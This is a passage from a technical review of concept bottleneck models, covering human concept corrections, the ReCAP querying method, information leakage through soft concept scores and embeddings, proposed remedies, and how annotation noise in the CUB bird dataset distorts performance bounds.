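Furby and colleagues counted a change as an error correction if the person moved the concept's slider only once for that example and set it close to 0 or 1. Many of the other changes were experiments to see how the model would respond, which have no equivalent in simulated interventions. The number of changes a person makes is therefore a poor measure of how many mistakes they found.

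Seeing and changing concepts brought people's decisions closer to the model's but did not make them significantly more accurate. Showing concept predictions without letting people change them had a similar effect on accuracy. In the dermatology study, only 14 changes altered a label, so the experiment could hardly have detected a modest benefit. It does show that the drop in a simulated curve does not predict how much a team of people and models will gain.

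Deliberately wrong concept values can serve as a control. *REC-CBM* (2026) tests a model that grades written answers by predicting a score for each item in a rubric. It replaces the predicted scores with correct, random or deliberately wrong ones. Correct scores made the grades more accurate, with most of the improvement coming from the first few replacements. On a dataset with a three-level scale, wrong scores reduced accuracy more than random ones, which were sometimes right or nearly right. If f ignored the concepts, none of these replacements would change the grades. The comparison can therefore show that f uses the concepts, but not that the rubric is complete.

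### Asking a concept predictor that can be wrong

*ReCAP* (Nahiduzzaman, Bab-Hadiashar and colleagues, 2026) chooses concepts one at a time, without human correction. For each concept, a trained predictor outputs "present", "absent" or, when it is too uncertain, nothing. The diagnosis uses only the answers obtained so far. A curve of accuracy against the number of concepts queried therefore ends at the accuracy reached with all the predicted concepts, not at the accuracy of the concept oracle.

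If H is the set of answers so far, p(H) is the share of cases that fit them, and p(y | H) is the probability of diagnosis y among those cases, the method tries to reduce

R(H) = p(H)² [1 − Σ_y p(y | H)²]

R is the chance that two randomly chosen cases both fit the answers and have different diagnoses. In the two-bit example, R is 0.5 at the start, 0.125 after one bit and 0 after both. A rule that selects the most informative concept would assign no value to either bit, because one bit alone leaves the label at 50–50.

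In a simulation with eight concepts, including such a pair, ReCAP reached 79.9% accuracy after two questions, close to the 83.8% possible with all eight. The information-based rule stayed between 70% and 81% from two to seven questions. After only one question, however, the information-based rule was more accurate, with 62.1% compared with 51.1% for ReCAP.

The formula does not identify useful pairs in advance, because an irrelevant concept present in half of the cases also lowers R from 0.5 to 0.125. The weak cues in the simulation were present in only 15% of cases, and an irrelevant concept that rare would leave R at 0.31. ReCAP therefore selected the pair partly because each of its concepts was present in about half of the cases. Nahiduzzaman and colleagues found that ReCAP's advantage narrowed as the weak cues became more common and reversed when the interaction between the two concepts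 was weak or absent.

Across five medical datasets, ReCAP was right on 85.8% of cases using an average of 2.0 concepts, compared with 83.8% and 4.7 concepts for the competing method with the most reliable explanations. Of ReCAP's correct diagnoses, 9.6% relied on at least one wrong concept, compared with 27.1% for the other method. Using fewer concepts gives fewer chances for a mistake, and this explained the whole improvement in reliability in the simulation, where every concept was equally error-prone. On images of blood cells, ReCAP was more reliable than the other methods even with the same number of concepts, so it also chose concepts that the predictor got right more often.

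No choice of questions can recover information that the concept predictor has lost. Assuming that the true concepts contain everything the image reveals about the diagnosis, Nahiduzzaman and colleagues derive the smallest average squared difference between the diagnosis probabilities based on the image and those based on the predictor's answers:

minimum difference = E[G(y | ĉ)] − E[G(y | c)]

G is the bracketed expression in the formula for R, with probabilities conditioned on either the predicted or the true concepts. The minimum is the concept-prediction gap for ideal label predictors, measured in squared probabilities instead of wrong labels. Reducing this minimum requires a better concept predictor or a person who supplies correct concept values.

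## Why do predicted concepts sometimes beat annotated ones?

Nahiduzzaman and colleagues assume a complete concept list, so their minimum can't be negative. If the list is incomplete, predicted concepts can be more useful than annotated ones because of leakage, the extra information about the label that they contain.

### Cats, dogs, fur and tails

Havasi and colleagues explain leakage with a classifier that has two concepts, "fur" and "tail". Cats and dogs have both, so the annotated values are 1 and 1 for every photograph, and a concept oracle does no better than chance. Suppose that g scores fur at 0.96 and tail at 0.94 when the animal looks like a cat, and swaps the two scores when it looks like a dog. Both scores always round to the correct value of 1, but f can use the difference between them and predict "cat" when the fur score is higher. If the scores are in the right order for 95%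 of photographs, the label error is 5%, compared with 50% for the oracle, and the concept-prediction gap is −45 points.

Joint training rewards g for doing this. Suppose g would otherwise score both concepts at 0.95. Moving one score up and the other down by 0.01 raises the usual logarithmic concept loss by about 0.0001 per photograph, while the label loss can fall from 0.69 to about 0.20. The concept weight λ would have to exceed 4,000 for the shift to increase the total loss. Even then, g could halve the shift, which would cut the added concept loss to a quarter, and f could compensate with larger weights.

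The code stops working as soon as someone confirms a concept. If a person looks at a dog and sets "fur" to 1, f receives 1 for fur and 0.96 for tail and predicts "cat". The label is now wrong, even though the person's value was correct and g's original value was also correct after rounding.

A negative gap is at least easy to notice. Leakage can also leave the gap positive but too small. Add frogs, which have neither fur nor a tail, and let the three animals be equally common. The oracle is right on every frog and half of the other animals, or 66.7% of photographs. Suppose g gets both concepts wrong on 12% of the photographs of each animal. When g correctly reports fur and a tail, f still has to choose between cat and dog, and leakage helps it choose:

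| Share of these choices that are right | Label accuracy | Concept-prediction gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no leakage) | 58.7% | +8.0 |
| 60% | 64.5% | +2.1 |
| 90% | 82.1% | −15.5 |

The concept error is 12% in every row. The gap is zero at about 64%, so someone who looked only at label errors would conclude that g makes no mistakes that matter.

### Leakage without joint training

In sequential training, g never receives the task labels, so nothing trains it to encode them. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* shows that leakage occurs anyway. The researchers trained a model to predict whether handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset, were odd or even. The concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5", but the researchers removed every 4 and 5 from the training and test images. Both annotated values were therefore always 0, and half of the digits were odd, so an f with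 annotated concepts could reach only 50% accuracy. An f trained on the frozen g's probabilities reached 69%, which makes the concept-prediction gap −19 points.

The probabilities could all be low but still differ. Each one depends on the image's distance from g's boundary for that concept, so it also contains information about where the image lies relative to other images. The score for "is a 4" had a correlation of −0.72 with the image's position along the direction of greatest variation, and that position alone predicts odd or even with 86% accuracy.

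Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, constructed a dataset that makes the geometry visible. The inputs are points in a plane, drawn from four clusters at different heights:

| Height of the cluster's centre | Concept | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| −1 | 0 | 1 |
| −2 | 0 | 0 |

Each concept value occurs equally often with each label, so the concept is useless for predicting the label. To predict the concept, g only has to learn a boundary near height 0. But its soft score rises with height, so a point just below the boundary gets a less extreme score than a point far below it. The score is therefore enough to tell all four clusters apart. Rounding the score leaves only the information about which side of the boundary a point is on.

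For f, Lockhart and colleagues used a classifier that looks up the three training examples with the most similar concept scores and takes a majority vote of their labels. With this f, the results do not depend on whether a second network trained well. These are the average label accuracies:

| Dataset | Soft concepts | Hard concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Concept unrelated to the label (the four clusters) | 85.6% | 49.5% |
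| Concept absent from every example | 98.1% | 47.4% |
| Odd or even digits, with the concepts' two digits removed | 67.3% | 50.5% |
| Odd or even digits, all digits included | 64.2% | 59.6% |

In the last row, the two concepts identify two of the ten digits, one odd and one even, and the other eight are evenly split between odd and even. An oracle would therefore score about 60%, which is what the hard concepts achieved. Leakage added about 5 points in this row, compared with 17 when the two digits were missing.

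The concept-prediction gap can be negative even when the concept predictor g makes many mistakes. *Promises and Pitfalls* also describes a dataset with two input features and three mutually exclusive concepts. A label predictor reached 74.5% accuracy on the annotated concepts. The concept predictor chose the right concept 87.0% of the time, yet a label predictor trained on its raw scores reached 95.9% accuracy, a gap of −21.4 points.

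The bottleneck model reached 95.9% accuracy, compared with 99.3% for a black-box model on the same data. This gap mostly reflects how much of the input's geometry g preserves, so its small size doesn't show that the three concepts cover almost everything relevant to the label. How much g preserves depends on design choices. For example, squeezing its outputs into the range from 0 to 1 lowered the bottleneck model's accuracy to 89.5% with the same three concepts.

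### Leakage about the label and about other concepts

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* separates two forms of leakage, as does *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025). In Espinosa Zarlenga's notation, adapted to the symbols used here, a predicted concept ĉᵢ leaks information about the label if

I(ĉᵢ; y) > I(cᵢ; y)

and about another concept cⱼ if

I(ĉᵢ; cⱼ) > I(cᵢ; cⱼ)

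In the cat and dog example, the score for "fur" leaks information about the label, because it helps tell cats from dogs and the annotated value does not. If the score were instead higher for animals with whiskers, and "whiskers" were also on the concept list, it would leak information about another concept.

Both forms appear in an experiment in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* with three independent yes-or-no concepts, where the label is 1 if at least two are present. Performance was measured by AUC, the chance that a score ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing. With one concept missing from the list, a network given the other two annotated concepts reached 0.875 and a joint bottleneck model reached 0.999. An AUC of 0.875 is exactly the best possible from the two annotated concepts, because they determine the label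 only when they agree, which is half the time. Otherwise, the label is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The highest possible accuracy from these two concepts is therefore 75%, not the "about 83%" given in the paper. The joint model exceeded 90% accuracy for every λ up to 0.1.

Each of the two predicted concepts also predicted the missing one with an AUC of about 0.75, although the three concepts are independent in the data. When all three were on the list, each predicted concept still predicted the other two with an AUC of about 0.65. Predicted concepts can therefore leak information about other concepts even when the list is complete.

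It need not affect the comparison with the oracle, because the oracle already receives the correct values of all the listed concepts. What matters there is the information about the label that the whole set of predictions adds to the whole set of annotations. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* uses this quantity as its definition of leakage:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

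H is the remaining uncertainty about the label. For the cats and dogs, it falls from 1 bit to 0.29 bits, so the leakage is 0.71 bits. Since ĉ comes from the input, leakage in this sense can't exceed I(y; x | c), the information about the label that is in the input but not in the annotated concepts. That information is zero whenever the concept list meets the condition for the bound.

The concept-by-concept measures can miss leakage that the overall measure captures. Suppose that g gives "fur" a score of 0.96 in bright photographs and 0.94 in dark ones. It then gives "tail" the same score as "fur" if the animal is a cat, and the other of those two scores if it is a dog. If brightness is unrelated to the animal, one can tell which animal it is only by comparing the two scores.

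### When f receives more than the displayed score

Some models don't need to hide information in small differences between scores. A concept embedding model represents each concept by a vector of, say, 16 numbers. From the image, it computes one vector for "present" and another for "absent", then mixes them according to the predicted probability:

vectorᵢ = ĉᵢ × (present vector)ᵢ + (1 − ĉᵢ) × (absent vector)ᵢ

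The user sees a single score ĉᵢ for each concept, but the label predictor f receives a vector. For the 112 concepts of CUB, f receives 1,792 numbers in total. The "present" vector for fur can differ between cats and dogs even when the displayed score is 1.00 for both.

Correcting a concept sets ĉᵢ to 0 or 1, which selects one of the two vectors but doesn't change their contents. Even with every concept corrected, a concept embedding model therefore still receives information from the image and is not a concept oracle. Its accuracy is not an upper bound set by the concept list, and can be higher than any model could reach from the annotated values alone. It can also be lower when the extra information takes a form that f was not trained on, as happened for the robots with unfamiliar feet.

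The same problem can cause a test to miss leakage. *Promises and Pitfalls* examined concept whitening, a method that removes correlations between concept representations. The representations passed the method's own purity tests, yet each still predicted all three concepts in the experiment. The purity tests summarised each representation in one number, whereas the label predictor used all of it. Uncorrelated representations can also still depend on each other.

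### What each remedy throws away

Hard concepts stop g from encoding the animal in the difference between 0.96 and 0.94, but they also discard real uncertainty, which can be useful evidence. In another of Lockhart and colleagues' datasets, the concept is easy to read for examples with label 1 but impossible for examples with label 0. The annotated concept carries no information about the label, but f should favour label 0 when g is uncertain. Accuracy was 99.7% with soft concepts and 51.9% with hard ones. By the formula above, this is leakage, even if g outputs exactly the right probability of the concept.

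To keep this uncertainty, Lockhart and colleagues ran g many times with some of its units randomly switched off, then averaged the rounded outputs. The average shows how much g's rounded predictions vary between runs. This method restored accuracy to 95.2% on this dataset and left it at 49.7% on the four clusters, as it should. On a third dataset, where the concept was ambiguous only near the boundary, the method reached just 59.5%, compared with 99.5% for ordinary soft scores. Either the method missed most of the useful uncertainty, or most of that 40-point difference was leakage. The average is also a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the image, so it could leak too when the runs disagree.

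The hard models of Havasi and colleagues average f's predictions over random sets of concept values, so they also account for both possibilities when g is uncertain. But they can't use the uncertainty itself to predict the label, because f learned from annotated values. On the dataset where uncertainty indicates label 0, f would predict 50–50 for either concept value, so the average would also be 50–50.

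Even after rounding, g's mistakes can leak information about the label. Suppose no animal in the photographs wears a collar, but g wrongly reports one in 20% of dog photographs and in no cat photographs. An f trained on these hard predictions can call every animal with a reported collar a dog and the rest cats, which gives 60% accuracy instead of 50%. In *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models*, Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) cite an experiment from *Promises and Pitfalls* as evidence that meaningless hard concepts can leak information. In that experiment, 100 randomly defined concepts predicted whether a digit was odd or even with 78% accuracy in hard form and 92% in soft form.

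The 78% may not be leakage in the sense used here. Each concept recorded whether a randomly weighted sum of the pixel values fell below a threshold. All the weights were positive, so the concepts roughly measured how much ink the image contained. The only digits were 0, 1, 6 and 7, and the even ones usually contain more ink. Correct values of these concepts would therefore predict the label too, even though the concepts have no recognisable names.

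As a remedy, Sun and colleagues replace the trained f with a fixed table of which concepts belong to which class. The score of a class is the sum of the probabilities of its concepts. If cats and dogs have the same concepts, they always get the same score, whatever small differences g introduces. However, the label loss still trains g, so if "retractable claws" belongs only to cats, g can raise its probability because the animal's face looks like a cat's, even with no claws in view.

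In independent training, f learns only from annotated values, so it can't learn g's code. In the cat and dog example, f sees the same input for every training photograph, so training doesn't teach it to respond to the difference between the scores. But f also can't adapt to g's mistakes or learn when an uncertain score is informative. Soft scores can still help an independent f by accident. If a half-visible bone spur tends to go with an intermediate grade, a score of 0.5 can lead to a better prediction than an annotated 0 or 1. This may be why the independent model did slightly better than the oracle with some single concepts on the knee X-rays.

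A researcher can also leave the original f out of the comparison and train a fresh classifier, or probe, on the frozen concept scores. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) sorts the concepts by how strongly their annotated values correlate with the label, starting with the weakest. It then trains two linear classifiers on the first ℓ concepts, one on predicted and one on annotated values:

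gap(ℓ) = F₁(predicted) − F₁(annotated)

F₁ measures accuracy, balancing false alarms against misses. A large gap when ℓ is small suggests leakage, because the annotated values of those concepts carry little information about the label.

The probe shows what information is available, not whether the model's own f uses it, and the result depends on the kind of probe. On Lockhart and colleagues' four clusters, the label alternates as the score rises, so a linear classifier with a single threshold can get at most three clusters right, while a more flexible one can get all four. Wrong concept predictions also lower the first term, so the gap could be zero even with leakage, if the two effects cancel. Giving one probe the annotated values and another both the annotated and the predicted values would avoid this, since the second probe has everything the first has. The difference in their log losses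 would estimate I(y; ĉ | c), though it would still count genuine uncertainty about the concepts as leakage.

### The case for keeping some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that researchers should control leakage rather than try to eliminate it. If the concept list is incomplete, the missing information has to reach f some other way, or the model will be inaccurate. He considers leakage benign if the representations contain the label information that the annotated concepts lack, and if each concept's own information is in a separate component that a correction can replace without changing the rest.

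The four-class example shows why the second condition matters. When the concept list includes only the first bit and the model encodes its prediction of the second bit in the first bit's score, the model is right 81% of the time. Correcting the first bit overwrites that prediction, and accuracy falls to 50%. If the model stores its prediction of the second bit in a separate number r, accuracy is again 81%, but correcting the first bit raises it to 90%.

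To encourage the second arrangement, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss, the label loss when every listed concept has its annotated value:

L_int = E[L_Y(f(c, r), y)]

In a plain bottleneck model, r is empty and this is the loss that independent training minimises for f. With r, the lowest achievable value of the logarithmic loss is

H(y | c, r) = H(y | c) − I(y; r | c)

Training cannot change H(y | c), so minimising the loss means filling r with as much of the missing information as possible. This is the argument for the first condition. For the second, Espinosa Zarlenga relies on neural networks' tendency to learn simple solutions, since using the corrected value in place is simpler than storing a second copy of the concept elsewhere. He supports this hypothesis with experiments, not a proof.

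His main experiments use CUB with seven of the 28 concept groups, or 22 of the 112 concepts. A hybrid model adds 500 unnamed numbers to the 22 concept scores:

| Model on CUB with 22 concepts | Label accuracy before correction | Concept AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 47.6% | 0.939 |
| Hybrid, trained with L_int | 73.3% | 0.937 |

After several corrections, the hybrid model was also more accurate than the independent model with every concept corrected. Without L_int, correcting concepts hardly improved large hybrid models. In separate runs that varied the number of concepts, using fewer concepts hurt independent models more than models that allow more leakage.

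Espinosa Zarlenga trained a network with L_int but no concept loss. During training, he overwrote 22 of its internal units with annotated concept values. The units learned to predict the corresponding concepts with an average AUC of 0.81, and correcting them improved the label predictions. This is good evidence that training with corrections can align parts of a network with concepts.

The critics' experiments contradict these results less than they seem to. Havasi and colleagues argue that correction destroys information, but their argument applies to models that store the leaked information in the concept scores. Espinosa Zarlenga's successful models mostly store it where corrections don't affect it. His own results show the critics' problem in models that do store it in the scores. On AwA2 with nine of the 85 concepts, joint models with ordinary scores beat the independent model before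 correction when he trained them with L_int, but their accuracy dropped at first as he corrected concepts.

His reply on interpretability is less convincing. Critics object that a user can't reconstruct a leaky model's reasoning from the concepts it displays. He answers that no model's predictions can be fully explained by an incomplete list of concepts. But a hard model without leakage computes the label from the displayed concepts alone, so an incomplete list makes it less accurate but doesn't hide any of f's inputs from the user.

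He also compared the five concepts with the largest weights for each species. The hybrid and independent models shared an average of 4.31 of the five, close to the 4.45 shared by two independent models with different random starting points. Without L_int, the overlap was 2.01. The named concepts therefore seem to play a similar role in both models. However, the comparison leaves out the combined effect of many smaller weights, and the hybrid model has 500 unnamed inputs. The two models predict the concepts about equally well, so something other than the 22 concept scores must account for most of the hybrid model's 26-point advantage.

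Leaked information may include shortcuts, such as a background that happens to go with one species. Espinosa Zarlenga regards this as a general problem of neural networks and does not try to rebut the concern. That is fair, but a bottleneck with hard concepts and an independent f at least limits which shortcuts can reach the label, and the extra path removes that limit. L_int does not restore it, because a shortcut that works on the training images also lowers this loss. On SUN, a dataset of scenes with only about 20 images per class, he randomly switched off 75% of the extra units during training to stop them from memorising the examples.

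*Promises and Pitfalls* suggests using leakage as a diagnostic. If soft concepts predict the label better than hard ones, the concept list may be irrelevant to the task, or an expert may need to split a concept into more useful parts. The list can then grow to include what the model was using, whereas Espinosa Zarlenga's approach leaves some of it unnamed.

With benign leakage, the score on annotated concepts measures f(c, r), not f(c). In the four-class example, that score is 90%, while the concept oracle scores 50%. The 40-point gap comes from information in the image that the concept list lacks, and a researcher can measure the gap only by training a separate oracle without r.

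## What happens to the bound when the annotations are wrong?

Annotation mistakes can lower or raise the concept oracle's score. In the four-class example, the list contains both bits, and the image reveals each bit correctly 90% of the time. Suppose the annotators get each bit wrong at random with probability q, in both the training and the test data. The oracle then predicts the right class only when both annotations are right, so its accuracy is (1 − q)². With enough training data, the bottleneck model and the black box stay at 81%, because random mistakes in fewer than half of the annotations don't change g's best prediction.

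| Annotation error rate | Concept oracle | Bottleneck and black box | Concept-prediction gap | Missing-concept gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 81% | +19 | −19 |
| 5% | 90% | 81% | +9 | −9 |
| 10% | 81% | 81% | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 64% | 81% | −17 | +17 |

The concept list is complete in every row, but at an annotation error rate of 20%, the gaps suggest that the list lacks concepts and that g makes no mistakes that matter. The annotations no longer meet the condition for the bound, because the image can reveal a bit that the annotator got wrong. At an error rate of 10%, Havasi and colleagues' completeness score falls from 1 to about 0.72, assuming that the annotators' mistakes are independent of g's. Annotation errors also lower measured concept accuracy. At an error rate of 20%, g gets 90% of the bits right but agrees with only 74% of the annotations.

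Collecting several annotations for each example would expose the problem. If five annotators are each independently wrong 20% of the time, their majority vote is wrong only 5.8% of the time. The oracle's accuracy would rise from 64% to 89%, and the missing-concept gap would fall from +17 to −8. Better annotations of the listed concepts could not make up for a concept missing from the list.

Mistakes that depend on the label have the opposite effect. An annotator who can't see a concept in the image but knows the class might fill in that class's typical value. The oracle then receives information about the label that isn't in the image, as it does from the default zeros in the knee dataset. CUB, the bird dataset, can show either effect, depending on which version of its annotations a researcher uses.

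### Two sets of annotations for the same birds

The two versions are the crowdworkers' instance-level marks and the class-level values that Koh and colleagues derived from them by majority vote. They used a vote partly because the crowdworkers, who were not bird experts, used similar descriptions inconsistently. For the same species, some marked a red belly and others a rufous (reddish-brown) one. Shin and colleagues note that voting improves overall performance but can harm fairness.

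f can use the class-level values to look up the species, and a linear f reached 99.8% accuracy this way in the experiments of Park and colleagues. This score shows that the descriptions differ between species, but not that they match the photographs. An oracle could score 100% even if a researcher replaced each species' description with a different random string of eight zeros and ones.

Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers to predict the species from the crowdworkers' original marks for the same 112 concepts. The best classifier, a network with two hidden layers, was right on 37.5% of the test photographs, compared with 0.5% for guessing. Without the marks for parts that the crowdworker could not see, the network again reached 37.5%, boosted decision trees reached 36.0% and logistic regression reached 32.5%.

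The two-gap calculation gives opposite results for the two sets of annotations:

| Label error on CUB | Class-level annotations | Instance-level annotations |
|---|---|---|
| Concept oracle | about 0% | 62.5% |
| Bottleneck model | 24.0% (independent) | 41.8% (joint) |
| Black box | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| Concept-prediction gap | +24.0 | −20.7 |
| Missing-concept gap | −17.5 | +45.0 |

With class-level annotations, the concept list looks complete, and wrong concept predictions seem to cause all of the error. Switching to instance-level annotations makes the same list look badly incomplete, and the predicted concepts then seem better than the annotated ones.

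Koh and colleagues trained the independent model and the black box with the image network Inception-v3, while Saralajew and colleagues trained the joint model with a smaller network, ResNet18. The exact sizes of the gaps therefore mean little, but the changes of sign don't depend on combining the two studies. Saralajew and colleagues also trained a joint ResNet18 model on class-level annotations, with a label error of 27.4%. Within their study, the concept-prediction gap changes from +27.4 to −20.7 points. The missing-concept gap also changes sign for any black box with a label error between 0% and 62.5%.

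### Why the two sets disagree

Saralajew and colleagues give three reasons why the class-level values and the crowdworkers' marks agree only about 82% of the time. A bird's pose, an obstruction or low resolution may hide a part that the class-level value still describes. The majority vote also removes differences within a species. If 60% of a species' photographs show black males and 40% show brown females, every bird gets the label "black wings", which is wrong for the females. Finally, the crowdworkers made mistakes, such as marking body and tail colours in a photograph that shows only the head.

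Hidden parts probably explain less of the disagreement than the first cause suggests. In about 64% of the mismatches, the crowdworker marked a concept as present but its class-level value is "absent". A crowdworker who can't see a tail has no reason to mark its colour, though they may have guessed. Restricting the comparison to marks rated "definitely" discards about 45% of the pairs but raises agreement only to about 84%. Variation within species and disagreements about terms such as "red" and "rufous" must therefore account for much of the mismatch. Even so, agreement is lowest for the concepts hardest to see, such as details of the tail and wings.

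The 82% figure is also a reason to question high concept accuracy. Saralajew and colleagues argue that a g that reported only what each photograph shows would match about 82% of the class-level values, whereas their joint model matches 94.8%. Much of the difference would have to come from recognising the species and filling in its typical features. That is plausible, but their appendix overstates the case by calling 82% the exact score of a perfect concept predictor. This treats every annotation as correct, and a perfect predictor would not repeat the crowdworkers' mistakes. If many of the mismatches are such mistakes, a perfect predictor could score well above 82%.

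### Why 37.5% is not a ceiling

Saralajew and colleagues call their result the centre of a "reference band" instead of an upper bound because the annotations are noisy and a model can use visual evidence that a yes-or-no annotation leaves out. For example, a crowdworker can only say whether a wing is red, but a model's soft score may also reflect how red it is. Some of the joint model's lead over the oracle could therefore come from better evidence about the named concepts.

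The amount of training data is another reason for caution. Saralajew and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to the annotations because three kinds of classifier gave similar results. However, all three were trained on only about 24 photographs per species, each with 112 noisy annotations. They might all improve with more data, so 37.5% may underestimate the accuracy possible even with these annotations.

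Models trained on noisy marks can also average out individual mistakes. The joint model trained on instance-level marks matched 80% of the marks in the test data but 84% of the class-level values, which it was not trained on. This may mean that g learned what most crowdworkers would say about a bird. But the crowdworkers' marks are "present" about five percentage points more often than the class-level values are. A model biased towards "absent" would therefore match the class-level values better without having corrected any mistakes.

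The joint model's concept predictions had an average AUC of only 0.64, where 0.5 is chance, yet the model classified the species correctly in 58.2% of photographs. Better concept evidence alone is therefore unlikely to explain its lead over the oracle.

### What the concept scores contain

Saralajew and colleagues looked for the source of the extra accuracy by training linear probes to predict the species from a model's displayed concept scores, both soft and hard. They tested the joint model and a concept embedding model, whose f receives vectors instead of these scores.

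| Model and training annotations | Model's own label accuracy | Probe on soft scores | Probe on hard scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint, instance-level | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% |
| Concept embedding, instance-level | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% |
| Joint, class-level | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% |
| Concept embedding, class-level | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% |

For the concept embedding models, the probes on soft scores fall 15.3 and 7.2 points short of the models' own accuracy. A probe on the vectors recovered nearly all the difference, so the vectors held the information missing from the displayed scores. The joint model has no such vectors, and its smaller shortfalls may arise because the probe and the model's own f learned under different conditions.

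Rounding lowers the soft-score probe's result by 5.1 points for the instance-level joint model but by only 0.6 for the class-level one. Researchers often use hard concepts to prevent leakage, but with class-level annotations the hard values identify the species. If g recognises a crow and outputs the standard crow values, f can identify the species without using small differences between scores. Saralajew and colleagues tested this by rounding the concept embedding model's scores and choosing the species whose class-level values differed from them in the fewest places. This rule was right for 70.5% of photographs.

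Even the hard scores of the instance-level joint model gave 52.1% accuracy, well above the 37.5% from the crowdworkers' marks, so small variations in soft scores can't explain the lead. The pattern of presences and absences that g predicts must contain more information about the species than the recorded pattern does, whether because g corrects some marks or because its mistakes depend on the species.

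### How much depends on seeing the whole bird

A network can predict a wing colour from the bird's head or the background if these reveal the species. Saralajew and colleagues tested how much this matters by limiting how far the network could see. They used BagNet, an image network in which each feature depends on one small square patch, and compared it with ResNet50, whose features can depend on most or all of the image. They trained g on class-level concepts without any label loss, then fitted a linear probe to its frozen scores:

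| Image network | Patch size in pixels | Concept accuracy | Label accuracy of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Most or all of the image | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| BagNet-33 | 33 × 33 | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| BagNet-17 | 17 × 17 | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| BagNet-9 | 9 × 9 | 76.2% | 15.9% |

The images were 224 pixels wide, so the largest patch covered about 2% of the area. Label accuracy was 29 points lower with BagNet-33 than with ResNet50. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that most of the species information in the ResNet50 scores came from outside a local patch.

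Some of that information is legitimate. A patch this small may not contain enough of the bird to judge its shape or a pattern that covers several parts, and the concept error more than doubled. ResNet50 and BagNet also differ in more than patch size, so the researchers do not treat the 29 points as an exact causal effect. The higher concept error is also ambiguous, because a g that can't infer hidden features from the species will get more class-level values wrong.

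Adding the label loss to BagNet-33 raised the probe's accuracy from 43% to 55% while concept accuracy fell from 90.4% to 70.6%, so the extra 12 points can't come from more accurate concepts. Label accuracy also depends on how the network computes its scores. It dropped to 65% with ResNet50 and 21% with BagNet-33 when all the concepts had to share one internal representation. These models used only the direction of each representation, not its length. In a separate experiment with a standard bottleneck, removing the lengths reduced label accuracy from 39.8% to 3.4%, so length can also carry species information.

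Saralajew and colleagues note that BagNet-33's 43% accuracy is close to the 37.5% from the crowdworkers' marks. However, BagNet-33 learned from class-level values, which allow up to 100% accuracy. The same design trained on instance-level marks reached 25%, compared with 32.5% for logistic regression on the marks. Saralajew and colleagues place both 43% and 25% within the reference band but do not say how wide it is, so the agreement is only approximate.

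### Correct annotations from the wrong part of the image

A small patch limits what g can use but doesn't force it to look at the right part of the bird. For each concept, Saralajew and colleagues located the patch with the highest score and checked whether it lay near the part named in the concept:

| Part named in the concept | Trained on class-level values | Trained on instance-level marks |
|---|---|---|
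| Head or bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

With class-level annotations, the network often used the head to predict concepts about the body, wings and tail. That works in training because the head identifies the species, which determines all the other concept values. With instance-level annotations, the network did this less, although tails and legs remained difficult. The test covered only concepts that the network had correctly predicted as present, so it does not show where false positives came from.

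Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, show that a model can predict concepts accurately without relying on the matching parts of the image, even when every annotation is correct. They generated pictures of three playing cards, with the cards as concepts and the type of poker hand as the label. In one version, every straight flush consisted of the two, three and four of hearts. The model reached 99.99% concept accuracy, but for most concepts it did not rely on the matching card. Because the three cards always appeared together, it could predict them without telling them apart. In versions where the cards varied within each type of hand, usually 70–80% of the positive evidence for a concept came from the right card.

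On CUB, the same problem makes corrections harder to interpret. If the score for "brown belly" depends on the head, f learns to treat the score as evidence about the head. A person who corrects it by looking at the belly then gives f information about the belly instead. Saralajew and colleagues blurred the relevant part of the bird, though they did not test such corrections. The blurring lowered the concept embedding model's scores by an average of only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, but changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases. Someone who inspected the scores would usually not see why the prediction had changed.

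The study covers only CUB and one selection of 112 concepts, so its percentages do not carry over to other datasets.

### Random mistakes in the training annotations

Park and colleagues examined annotation errors more directly by starting with the class-level CUB values and flipping a fixed share of the training annotations at random. They then corrected every predicted concept at test time with the unflipped values. For independent training, this gives the concept oracle's score. The missing-concept gaps below use the 82.5% accuracy of Koh and colleagues' black box, which had the same type of image network and did not use concept annotations:

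| Training annotations flipped | Independent model | Concept oracle | Concept-prediction gap | Missing-concept gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74.3% | 99.8% | +25.5 | −17.3 |
| 10% | 57.7% | 98.4% | +40.7 | −15.9 |
| 20% | 50.3% | 95.7% | +45.4 | −13.2 |
| 30% | 23.3% | 89.4% | +66.1 | −6.9 |
| 40% | 4.0% | 53.1% | +49.1 | +29.4 |

The concept list is the same in every row, and its correct values still identify every species, but at 40% noise the missing-concept gap makes the list look as if it lacks important concepts. The oracle gets worse only because its f was trained on wrongly annotated examples. If the test annotations also contained mistakes, its score would be even lower.

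Much of this loss is avoidable. Each species has about 30 training photographs, so the random flips that Park and colleagues added tend to cancel out. A majority vote across a species' photographs would restore nearly every value at 20% noise and about 86% of them at 40%. But voting can't recover differences between individual birds, because it removes them along with the errors.

The independent model's accuracy fell much faster than the oracle's, even though average concept accuracy dropped only from 96.5% to 85.4%. The drop was concentrated in about 23% of the concepts for each species. At 40% noise, g was right on 39.6% of these and 98.6% of the others. For 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts with the most influence on the label were all in the low-accuracy group. One likely reason is that a species' distinctive features are rare across the dataset, so g defaults to predicting that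 they are absent.

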